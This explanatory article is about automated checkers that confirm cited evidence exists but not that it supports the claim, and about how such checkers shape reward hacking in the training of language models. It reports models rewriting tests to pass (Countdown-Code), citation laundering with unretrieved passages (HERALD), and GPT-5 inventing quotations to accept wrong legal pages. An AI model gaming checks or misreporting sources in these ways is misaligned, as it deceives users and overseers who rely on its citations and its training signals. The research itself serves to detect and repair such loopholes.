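# Automated checkers that verify evidence exists but not that it supports the claim

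## What a checker certifies when it accepts a piece of evidence

An automated checker is a program that accepts, rejects or scores a piece of work, such as a list of references, a mathematical proof or a suite of software tests. Language models now produce cited reports, proofs and code faster than anyone can read them, so people often leave the first reading, and sometimes the only one, to a checker. Developers also use checkers in training, where a model's output scores higher if the checker accepts it. Many checkers confirm only that a piece of evidence exists. Checking whether it supports the claim is harder, and people can easily assume that the checker's approval covers both.

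### Five citations for one claim

Suppose someone asks an AI research assistant whether exercising in the evening makes it harder to fall asleep. The assistant answers that moderate evening exercise does not delay sleep in healthy adults, and adds a citation. The claim is invented, and so are the five citations it might come with:

- a paper that does not exist, with a plausible title in a plausible journal;
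- a real paper about soil chemistry;
- a real paper about exercise and sleep whose participants only ever exercised in the morning;
- a real paper that found exactly what the assistant says, which the assistant never read and named from memory;
- a real paper with the same finding, which the assistant retrieved, read and based its answer on.

An *existence check* tests whether the cited item exists, for example whether an index lists the paper or the quotation appears in the source. A *provenance check* tests whether the system obtained the item it cites. A search agent is a model that sends queries to a search tool and reads the results, so its provenance check compares the citation with the log of those results. In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) use separate detectors for an invented identifier and for a real passage that no search returned. They note that a citation can pass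 the provenance check even if the passage doesn't entail anything.

A *support check* tests whether the evidence bears out the claim. In its strict form, entailment, anyone who accepts the evidence must also accept the claim. *Reliance* concerns whether different evidence would have changed the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation from one the model really used. They use the term post-rationalization for attaching a source to an answer the model would have given anyway. A search log cannot rule this out, since an assistant can retrieve a paper, ignore it, answer from memory and still cite it.

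| Citation | Existence | Provenance | Support | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented paper | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Soil chemistry | passes | passes if a search returned it | fails | unlikely |
| Morning exercise | passes | passes if a search returned it | fails | possible, through misreading |
| Right finding, never read | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Right finding, read and used | passes | passes | passes | passes |

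A *relevance check* tests whether the claim answers the question. It ignores the citation, so the claim here passes whichever paper is cited. If the person had asked whether evening exercise builds muscle, the sentence about sleep would be a *filler claim*, which is true and well supported but of no use to the person asking.

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks mathematical proofs written in Lean, certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the kernel does not certify that this statement matches the problem someone meant to solve. If whoever translates the problem writes two assumptions that contradict each other, anything follows from them, and the kernel will accept a proof with no bearing on the original question.

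A software test runs a piece of code and normally compares the result with an expected value. A test without this comparison passes whenever the code runs without crashing, so a sorting function that returns its list unsorted would pass.

### Why checkers start with existence

Looking up a reference takes one database query, which gives the same answer whoever runs it and doesn't require understanding the paper. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) reports that existing tools work this way, comparing references with databases such as PubMed and CrossRef to catch missing papers and wrong bibliographic details. Even when those details are correct, the text citing the paper can misreport its findings.

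The cost climbs quickly from there. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, graded the citations of 14 models on research questions with three tests of increasing difficulty. To see whether a link works, their program requests the page. To see whether the page is on the claim's topic, a language model reads up to 5,000 characters of it. To see whether the page supports the facts in the claim, a language model compares the two, and the researchers calibrated that judge by going through 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Every one of GPT-5.4's links worked, and fewer than half of its claims had support. The judge counted uncertain cases as failures, which pulls the last figures down somewhat, though hardly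 enough to close a gap of that size. (The topic test carries the label "relevant content" in their work. It does not test relevance in the sense above, whether the claim answers the question.)

Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes interpretation. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to define support, counts a statement as attributable to an identified source if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. One example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source gives a birth date in February 1943 and a release date in November 1968 but never mentions his age. The reader has to calculate it and take "his debut solo album" to mean Harrison's.

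In a harder example of theirs, a passage lists the running times of three films, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The times add up to 558, but the reader must already know that these films make up the trilogy and must assume that the claim is about the theatrical versions. People will disagree about how much background knowledge a reader can bring before the source itself no longer supports the claim, and whoever applies the definition sets the level of confidence.

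Some claims are only partly supported by their source. Haan uses the label "partially supported" when, for example, a claim states that exercise guarantees a 50% cut in the risk of heart disease but the source reports a cut of up to 50% in some studies. Even a fully supported claim can be false. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a claim can be fully attributable to a bad paper.

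### Rewards, policies and reward hacking

This matters more once the checker's verdict is used to train the model. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. In the basic method, the policy is given no correct answer to copy, and training moves it toward whichever of its own outputs score well.

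Developers like simple, fixed rules as rewards. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with one rule for the correct answer and one for the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers left out learned graders on reasoning tasks because they had found that models exploit such graders during large-scale training. For a maths problem with a known answer, a fixed rule comes close to rewarding what the developers want. An equally simple rule for a citation checks only that the cited source exists.

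Much of the work in later sections uses *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, and the algorithm scores each answer, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this comparison replaces the separate model that older methods train to estimate an answer's expected score. If the checker accepts five of eight answers (reward 1) and rejects three (reward 0), the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each accepted answer gets a weight of +0.77 and each rejected one gets −1.29. Training then makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. An accepted answer gets the same +0.77 whether its citation is good or worthless.

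*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward while doing worse at what its designers wanted it to measure. It is possible because most rewards are proxies. In an example from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), passing tests stands in for working code. Reward hacking is also very hard to rule out completely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and proves that, across all possible stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every useful checker is therefore hackable in principle, so knowing this about a particular checker reveals little about it.

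*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more usable definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. Existence checks fit this definition because, in ordinary writing, a real paper is far more likely to support the claim than an invented one, which makes existence a fair proxy for support. Hacking becomes a risk when training rewards existence alone.

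### When a substitute citation pays

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how good a checker has to be. An assistant earns a reward of 1 for any citation the checker accepts, and 0 otherwise. An honest search finds acceptable support 60% of the time. The assistant can always cite a real but irrelevant paper instead, and the checker catches the mismatch with probability *d*.

Honest search earns 0.6 on average, and substituting the unrelated paper earns an average of 1 − *d*, where *d* is the fraction of mismatches the checker catches. Substitution therefore earns more than honest search when *d* is below 0.4. A pure existence check has *d* = 0, so substitution earns 1 every time. If a checker catches 30% of mismatches, substitution still earns 0.7 on average.

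Whether a checker is good enough to favor honest search depends as much on the question as on the checker. If honest search succeeds only 10% of the time, the checker has to catch more than 90% of mismatches before honest search succeeds more often than submitting mismatched evidence. A checker that is good enough for easy questions can be too weak for hard ones, where supporting evidence is scarce and the temptation to submit a mismatch is greatest.

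A policy could also search honestly first and cite the unrelated paper only when the search fails, which earns 0.6 + 0.4(1 − *d*). This beats honest search alone for any *d* below 1. With *d* at 0.7, it earns 0.72. To remove this incentive, a rejected citation has to score lower than an honest blank. If a blank earns 0 and *d* is 0.7, a penalty of about 0.43 per rejected citation would be enough.

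Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same inequality for GRPO. They sort answers into good and bad, and define *J* as the rate at which the checker accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. With *p* for the probability of a bad answer, their equation for its change over training is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ(p)* the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of *J* settles the direction. If *J* is positive, bad answers die out, and a noisier checker only makes this slower. If *J* is negative, bad answers take over. In the toy example, the 60% success rate of honest search plays the part of the acceptance rate for good answers, so *J* is *d* − 0.4. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose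 when *J* was above zero and fell when it was below.

Even so, a substitution that would be rewarded may never appear. At *p* = 0 the right-hand side of the equation is zero, so training cannot amplify an answer that the policy never produces. Rare behaviour also grows slowly. With *d* = 0, substitution spreads several hundred times faster when it appears in 50% of answers than when it appears in 1%. If one answer in a thousand contains the substitution, a group of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including one, and a group of 64 has about a 6% chance. The standard form of GRPO also penalizes the policy for drifting away from its starting point.

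*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the numbers or the test. The reward depended on passing the test, plus a small term for format. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, and the rest got better at the puzzle. The researchers then took models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model. They had kept only examples that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. Most of these models then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

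How often a model hacks at the start of training is a poor guide to when hacking will take over. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks, across 325 training runs on coding problems. Some models that started with more hacking reached that point later than models that started with less. The timing also differed between runs with identical settings. Models tended to reach that point sooner when more answers were sampled per problem, as expected if a model first has to find the exploit by chance.

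### Three grades of evidence

A weak checker is therefore a long way from a corrupted model, and it takes three different findings to get from one to the other:

1. The checker accepts bad support.
2. The reward, with all its parts added up, gives bad support a higher score than the honest alternative.
3. A trained policy produces more bad support than a suitable comparison policy.

Feeding the checker bad citations and counting how many it accepts is enough to establish grade one. Grade two requires pairs of outputs for the same question. Grade one does not imply grade two. In the toy example, a checker with *d* = 0.7 accepts three in ten unrelated papers, yet substituting one every time earns half as much as honest search.

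OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents grades two and three for a harmless habit. From GPT-5.1 on, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creatures, and found that a reward for a "nerdy" personality tended to favour the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, which is a grade-two finding. It then compared mentions across stages of the same training and found that they rose, which is a grade-three finding. They rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied.

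The choice of comparison is often the weak point. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compares two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and links reinforcement learning with much more reward hacking, but siblings can differ in more than one respect. Liu and colleagues used a cleaner design. They trained the same starting model twice, with the same questions in the same order, and changed only one term of the reward. The model before training is another natural baseline, and including it can change the conclusion. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, studied three search agents whose training had rewarded correct answers, and found many citations to sources the agents had not used. The model all three were trained from did this at about the same rate, and only one agent was slightly worse. Without that baseline, the training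 would have seemed to cause the habit.

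## Checks that a cited work or quotation exists

The simplest existence check looks up one entry from a reference list. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 4,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, that found over 100 invented or garbled references in at least 53 papers. Each of those papers had got past at least three reviewers. Reviewers rarely look up every reference by hand, but a program can do it in seconds.

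### From a reference to a label

Abbonato's tool, a free web page, works roughly like this:

1. It strips formatting commands from the reference and sends the rest to Crossref, an index of over 140 million works, which returns up to three candidates. If Crossref returns nothing, the tool tries a second index, Semantic Scholar.
2. It compares the titles character by character and looks for each real author's surname in the reference.
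3. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100, or some detail disagrees, it also queries Semantic Scholar and a third index, OpenAlex. It flags any author who doesn't appear in all three as a possible invention.
4. It reports that the work exists if the score is above 50, and lists any problems.

The title comparison uses the Levenshtein distance, lev(*a*, *b*), which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

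$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{\text{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

The made-up titles "Evening exercise and sleep" and "Morning exercise and sleep" each have 23 letters without spaces, and three substitutions turn one into the other, so they are 87% similar. This measure is useful for matching titles despite typos, but here the three letters that differ are the ones that matter most to someone asking about evening exercise.

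The tool gives authors less weight than the title. When the titles are more than 80% similar but fewer than 90% of the authors match, it subtracts half the percentage of unmatched authors from the title score. A perfect title match with half the authors missing therefore scores 75. A further 20-point penalty for mismatched authors would leave 55, which still passes.

*CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for the comparison instead. The program searches much the same indexes for the closest real publication, and the model scores how well the reference describes it, from 0 to 10. A score of 7.25 or more is labelled Exact. A score of at least 1.25 but below 7.25 is labelled Minor, meaning that the paper exists but some details are wrong, and a lower score is labelled Major, meaning that no real paper matches.

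To test this, the researchers collected 982 real physics references. They left 356 unchanged and used a model to corrupt details in 300 and turn the other 326 into references to papers that don't exist. They used 190 of the resulting references to choose the cut-offs and the remaining 792 for the test. The program reached a macro-F1 of 88.7, the plain average of its F1 scores for the three labels. F1 combines precision, the share of references given a label that deserve it, with recall, the share of references deserving a label that get it. The program scored 98.3 on invented papers, 86.1 on unchanged references (Exact) and 81.7 on references with corrupted details (Minor). Invented references in real papers may be harder to catch than these, because a single model wrote all the fakes and 85% of the original references were on arXiv, a preprint server with good search tools.

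A checker can't confirm that a cited work exists just by following its identifier. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a search in which Google's NotebookLM listed a nonexistent article under a DOI (a publisher's permanent identifier) that belonged to an unrelated paper. A checker that only followed the DOI would have accepted the citation. CiteCheck has a second model re-examine cases where an identifier leads to a paper with a different title.

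Lookups can also flag real references as invented. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, at first overcounted invented biomedical references more than tenfold because the script treated a record as missing when the database temporarily refused a request.

An Exact label, then, means that an index holds a record whose title, authors, year and identifiers match the reference, apart from some formatting differences. The checker receives only the reference, not the claim, so the label can't show anything more. Of the five citations for evening exercise in the previous section, CiteCheck should reject the invented one and label the other four Exact, including the soil chemistry paper. Khajavi and colleagues say clearly that they don't test whether a cited work supports the claim.

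*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that compares a cited paper's title, authors, venue, year and identifier with scholarly records. It doesn't test whether the paper supports the claim, which is easy to miss given the subtitle, "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?" The checker has only two labels, so a real paper cited with a badly wrong author list gets the same label as a fabricated one. Even matching references to records isn't a solved problem, since GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught about 72% of the bad references that Shi and colleagues had collected from real manuscripts for their benchmark.

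### Quotations and numbers

A quotation gives a checker more to test, since its exact words must appear in the source. DeepMind's GopherCite, a question-answering model from 2022, backed its answers with passages from web documents, and its developers constrained its output so that it could quote only text that appeared in those documents. They still had people rate whether the passage supported the answer. Onweller and colleagues describe a more recent product, Anthropic's Citations API, as returning references that locate the cited text down to the character. Readers then don't have to search for the passage, but they still have to decide whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

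Al Kalbani and colleagues ran a test that separates checking whether a quotation exists from checking whether it supports the claim. They gave three AI tools the same 102 articles mentioning the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. They asked each tool to fill in a table with one row per article, including a supporting quotation, its page, and whether the article discussed the plume substantially or only in passing. A script then searched for every quotation, first on the page given and then in the whole article, ignoring differences in spacing and hyphenation.

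| Tool | Quotations found word for word | Passing mentions misread as substantial |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 100 of 100 | 66 of 84 |
| NotebookLM (Google) | 94 of 101 | 65 of 84 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 101 of 101 | 34 of 84 |

Codex made no errors in its quotations or page numbers, but it was the worst of the three tools at recognizing how the articles used the term. What counts as "substantial" use is a matter of judgement, and the standard here came from an earlier review whose lead author also worked on the test, so another expert might choose a different one. Only a much different standard would make Codex's results acceptable, because it misclassified 79% of the passing mentions.

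The opposite mistake appeared when the tools wrote full syntheses. NotebookLM attributed a sentence to a published article that doesn't contain it. The sentence came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. Searching the cited article for the sentence would expose the error, but searching the whole web would seem to confirm the quotation.

Numbers are even harder to check, because the same number can appear in many places by accident. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined research papers written by AI agents that had also run the experiments. The obvious check is to search the agent's result files for each reported number. In a hand-labelled sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. This check accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. One paper gave a model's result as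 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

Their alternative measures how many words a file entry shares with the sentence or table cell where the number appears, then repeats the comparison for ten nearby decoys (for 0.4583, values such as 0.4573 and 0.4593). The program certifies a number only if the overlap is large enough and beats all ten decoys. Of 85 numbers it certified, human annotators traced 78 to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a missing certification is very little reason to doubt a number.

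### The right case but the wrong page

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. A database lookup would have caught the fake cases. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, asked whether language models can catch a different problem, real cases cited for points they don't support.

Verma started with about 2,000 citations in US court opinions and 750 in legal briefs, and kept those that cite a case as direct support for a statement of law. Legal citations often give the exact page, so Verma could alter them in three ways. The easiest alteration substitutes an unrelated case. A harder one substitutes another case cited earlier in the same document, which was possible only for the court opinions because the briefs lacked enough surrounding text. The hardest keeps the case and changes only the page. The model received the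 paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page. It had to answer yes or no and explain why.

Verma ran fourteen configurations of thirteen models. On court opinions, five of them did as follows, in percent:

| Model | Caught: unrelated case | Caught: case from same document | Caught: wrong page | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
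|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 91.6 | 60.6 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 87.5 | 55.5 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 88.5 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 |

Across all fourteen, models caught 93–100% of unrelated cases in the two collections together, and 74–93% of cases taken from the same document. They caught 37–61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's detection of wrong pages in the opinions from 48.5% to 59.8%. GPT-4o had the top score on wrong pages, but it also rejected a third of the good citations.

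Verma attributes the misses to topical overlap. Another page of the same case usually concerns the same dispute and often the same legal doctrine, and the models treated that similarity as support. The table is consistent with this, since detection falls as the substitute gets closer to the original. GPT-5's explanations for accepting wrong pages also fit. In one example, a court opinion quotes the proposition that "statements must be analyzed in context" from page 364 of a case about a Trump casino. Verma changed the page to 371, which is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and produced a supporting quotation that isn't on the page. In roughly two-thirds of its misses, GPT-5 likewise wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it doesn't.

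A simple text search of the cited page should have caught many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples included a verbatim quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were missing from the page. The search would raise some false alarms where lawyers had used ellipses or bracketed changes, and it could not replace a check that the page supports the claim.

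Verma tried to get the same effect with a stricter prompt, which told the model to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. Detection of wrong pages rose by 10–28 percentage points on opinions and 7–36 on briefs. False alarms also rose, by 1–25 points, because the models had become more likely to flag any citation, including correct ones.

False alarms matter because most citations are correct. Suppose a brief has 100 citations and five point to the wrong page. At its ordinary rates for briefs, 77% detection and 14.4% false alarms, GPT-5 would catch about four of the five and flag about 14 of the 95 correct ones. A lawyer would then have to read about 18 pages instead of 100 to find four of the errors.

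The exact percentages are only rough. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs, so a few altered citations probably still supported the point, and the models were right to accept them. The errors are also artificial, and newer models have since come out. But the gap between unrelated cases and wrong pages is too large for mislabelling alone to explain.

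It also complicates the toy calculation in the previous section, which used a single number, *d*, for the share of mismatches that a checker catches. With the same model and prompt, *d* is close to 1 when the citation is to an unrelated case and nearer 0.5 when it is to the wrong page of the right case. If such a model supplied the reward, citing the wrong page would earn a much higher reward on average than citing an unrelated case. However, Verma only tested checkers and didn't train a model against one.

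### How often real sources fail to support the claim

According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. The ALCE benchmark, from the same year, automated this kind of check by using an entailment model to test whether the cited passages together supported each sentence and whether any were superfluous.

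SourceCheckup, by Wu and colleagues (2025), examined medical references. According to a summary by Al Kalbani and colleagues, between 50% and 90% of responses from seven language models were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. The response figures are higher partly because one unsupported statement is enough for a response to count as not fully supported.

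The range of 39–77% of claims supported that Onweller and colleagues found for newer systems, described earlier, is an average over ordinary use. They also varied how much searching two models could do. With at most 2 tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With up to 150 calls, the figures fell to 17% and 58%. Throughout, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on the right topic, so checking only the links would not have revealed the drop in support. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

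Jeong audited 4,863 citations that three open-weight models produced while using search tools to work on unsolved biomedical questions. About 35 of them (0.7%) were invented. One AI judge rated 15.9% of the real citations as not supporting the claim, and a second judge from a different developer rated 10.6% that way.

That sounds much better than Onweller and colleagues' results, but most of the difference may come from how the studies treated partial support. Jeong's main judge rated 46.7% of the real citations as partially supporting the claim and only 37.4% as fully supporting it, while Onweller and colleagues had no middle category. If only full support counts, the two studies' results are not far apart, so quoting either figure without saying whether partial support counts could mislead. Jeong's judges saw only titles and abstracts, although a second check of 149 citations using the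 full text gave nearly the same failure rate, 16.1%. Experts haven't yet checked the verdicts, and in a small trial non-experts flagged fewer citations than the AI judges did.

Some of these failures come from a wrong identifier rather than a misreading. In one of Jeong's examples, a model generated the claim that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective, with an identifier that leads to an eye study. The figure was roughly right, and its text named the correct trial. An existence check that tests only whether the identifier leads somewhere would pass this citation. A checker that compared the trial's name with the record behind the identifier could catch the error without judging whether the source supports the claim.

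### Adding a support check

SemanticCite, Haan's tool, reads the source as well as looking it up. It splits the full text into passages of about 500 characters, finds the 15 closest to the claim in meaning and the 15 closest in wording, and passes the best three to a language model. The model then labels the claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain. A crucial qualification outside those three passages never reaches the model. When the full text is behind a paywall, the tool uses the abstract instead.

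Haan trained small models for the job, and the best of them matched GPT-4.1's label on about 66% of 112 test citations. No person had labelled the test set, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1, and the true error rate could be higher or lower than a third.

Some claims need more than one source, which makes them harder to cite and to check. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa and another dates a coup there to 28 March 2004, so a complete citation needs both. When the models answered questions of this kind correctly, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary documents and Llama 3.3 70B cited only 49%. A tool like SemanticCite, which assesses each source separately, may label both documents as partial support even when together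 they fully support the claim. Buchmann and Gurevych built their test from questions with known evidence because they note that the accuracy of AI support checkers can fall to about 50% in complex cases, which is no better than chance for yes-or-no verdicts on a balanced set.

Having systems check their own claims can still help. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems received a set of papers and judged how closely each one matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the other 12. The rates are very uncertain with so few cases, but they suggest that some overstatement happens because systems don't check their claims, even though they are often able to.

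### Do existence checks push errors elsewhere?

Jeong's audit of three models found many more misused real sources than invented ones. With the main judge's figures, there were about 740 citations of real sources that did not support the claim and 35 citations of invented sources, a ratio of about 21 to 1. With the second judge's figures, the ratio is about 14 to 1. This is the pattern one would expect if existence checks had caused misused real sources to replace invented ones, but the audit covers only three models at one point in time, and at least two other explanations fit the result.

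Search tools, rather than checkers, may explain the low rate of invented citations. Haan cites a finding that GPT-5 invented 39% of its citations when it had no internet access. In Jeong's audit, the model that invented the most mainly invented clinical trial numbers, which it gave from memory. Giving a model a list of real papers reduces its need to invent one but gives it more chances to pick the wrong one.

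The other explanation is that the share of misused real sources rises only because the total number of errors falls. Suppose 60 of 100 bad citations are invented and the other 40 misuse real sources. A lookup that removes all the invented ones raises the share of misused sources from 40% to 100%, but there are still only 40 of them. In a real shift, that number would rise because the system or its user replaces rejected references with real ones that don't fit.

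To tell these apart, a study would need to run the same system on the same questions with and without an existence check, and count how many real citations per claim fail to support it in each condition. Jeong's audit doesn't make this comparison, so the idea that existence checks lead systems to misuse real sources instead of inventing fake ones is still a conjecture.

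## A search-agent reward that sometimes preferred passages the agent never retrieved

HERALD (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than Jeong's audit to the comparison that would settle such questions, though for provenance rather than existence. The researchers looked for bad citations that a search-agent reward scored well, then strengthened the check that had let them through. They trained a model with each version of the reward. The model trained with the original version didn't exploit the loophole.

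### Swapping one citation

The reward is a sum of several parts. An agent gains points for a good answer and for grounding it in citations, and loses points for using the search tool. Three detectors also subtract points for cheating:

- answering without searching;
- citing a real passage that no search returned;
- citing a passage that does not exist.

The questions come from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three public collections in which an answer usually needs facts from more than one passage. The agent runs on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and searches a fixed set of passages. A *trajectory* records each attempt's searches, the passages they returned, the answer and its citations.

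To test the reward, the researchers replace a citation in a saved trajectory and score both versions. Everything else, including the answer and the searches, stays the same, so any difference in score comes from the citation. The reward should give the altered version a lower score, so the swap counts as a success if the score stays the same or rises. This provides the paired outputs that a grade-two finding requires, although counting ties as successes makes the loophole look slightly bigger than counting only the cases where the bad citation scores higher.

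Replacing a citation with an invented identifier lowered the score in all 593 eligible questions. Replacing it with a real passage that the agent had never retrieved, which HERALD calls citation laundering, raised the score in 4.30% of cases. The researchers chose that passage without using the answer key. When they instead tried the available passages and kept the highest-scoring one, the figure rose to 6.66%. An agent that swapped its citations every time would usually lose points, so to exploit the loophole it would have to learn when a swap raises the score.

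The choice of passage also mattered. In a related comparison, the reward ranked the altered version first in 7.32% of cases when the researchers chose the new passage by its wording, and in 0.84% when they chose it more or less at random. Similarly, the closest substitutes were the hardest to catch in Verma's legal citations. On HotpotQA trajectories from four models, the highest-scoring swap succeeded between 10.57% and 19.60% of the time, so the loophole is not specific to one model.

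To find a repair, the researchers strengthened the three detectors in every combination, which gave eight versions of the reward. Strengthening only the provenance detector, with a penalty of 1.2, was the smallest change that stopped every swap. Both success rates fell to zero, with an upper bound of 0.50%. (If the true rate were 0.50%, a sample of 593 independent questions would contain no successes about 5% of the time.) The repair also stopped every swap for all four models on HotpotQA. It did not seem to reduce quality, since picking the best of eight saved answers with the new reward gave the same overall accuracy and citation quality as picking with the old one.

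A result of zero in this kind of audit can be misleading. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) also tests reward programs before training by feeding them deliberately bad answers. One program accepted none of 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. HERALD's zero is more informative because some of the same swaps succeeded before the researchers raised the penalty.

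### How a second penalty undid the first

Adding more checks did not always make the reward safer. HERALD also tested a broader reward with a further penalty of 0.8, based on the passages that the benchmark's answer key lists as support. With this reward, some swaps succeeded that the simpler repair had stopped.

In one example from MuSiQue, the answer and the searches stay the same, and the swap replaces the citation with a real passage that the agent never retrieved. The effect on the score depends on which penalties are in force:

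| Reward | Change in score from the swap |
|---|---|
| Base reward | +0.81375 |
| With the 1.2 provenance penalty | 0.81375 − 1.2 = −0.38625 |
| With the 0.8 support penalty as well | −0.38625 + 0.8 = +0.41375 |

The original citation had already incurred the support penalty. The swap triggers the provenance penalty but removes the support penalty, which gives back 0.8 of the 1.2 points it costs. In general, if *M* is the change in score from a swap before the new checks, the change afterwards is

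$$M' = M - \sum_j \lambda_j d_j$$

where *λ<sub>j</sub>* is the size of penalty *j*, and *d<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the swap triggers that penalty, −1 if the swap removes it and 0 if nothing changes. A new check can help the swap only when *d<sub>j</sub>* is negative, which requires an original answer that was already at fault.

The results fit this explanation. Under the broader reward, 6.33% of ordinary swaps and 13.92% of the highest-scoring swaps succeeded among answers that had incurred the support penalty, compared with 0.00% and 0.22% among the other answers. Every successful swap among the penalized answers removed the 0.8 penalty.

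The support penalty may have been working correctly. The new passage presumably satisfied the answer key where the old one had not, so the swap may have replaced a retrieved passage that didn't support the answer with an unretrieved one that did. Adding the penalties together allows a gain in support to offset a loss of provenance, and here the relative sizes of the penalties made the swap increase the reward.

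A larger provenance penalty would change that rate. For this example, the penalty would have to exceed 0.81375 + 0.8 = 1.61375. Another option is to compare answers on provenance first and use the rest of the score only to break ties. When the researchers tried this with the base reward on saved answers, the method never selected a swapped citation.

### Training with the stronger penalty

A reward that passes the swap test might still make no difference to the model it trains. Liu, Cui and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with the base reward and another with the stronger provenance penalty, with the same 5-million-token limit. They tested both on 256 questions from each benchmark.

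Averaged over the three benchmarks, the model trained with the stronger penalty did better on citations. Citation precision, the share of cited passages that the answer key lists as support, was 2.02 percentage points higher (95% interval 0.46 to 3.56). Support recall, the share of listed passages that the model cited, was 1.46 points higher (0.33 to 2.64), and unsupported citations fell by 1.69 points. Exact-match accuracy rose by 1.43 points, but the interval includes zero (−0.39 to 3.26). The researchers had set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. They could rule out a larger loss on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but not on MuSiQue.

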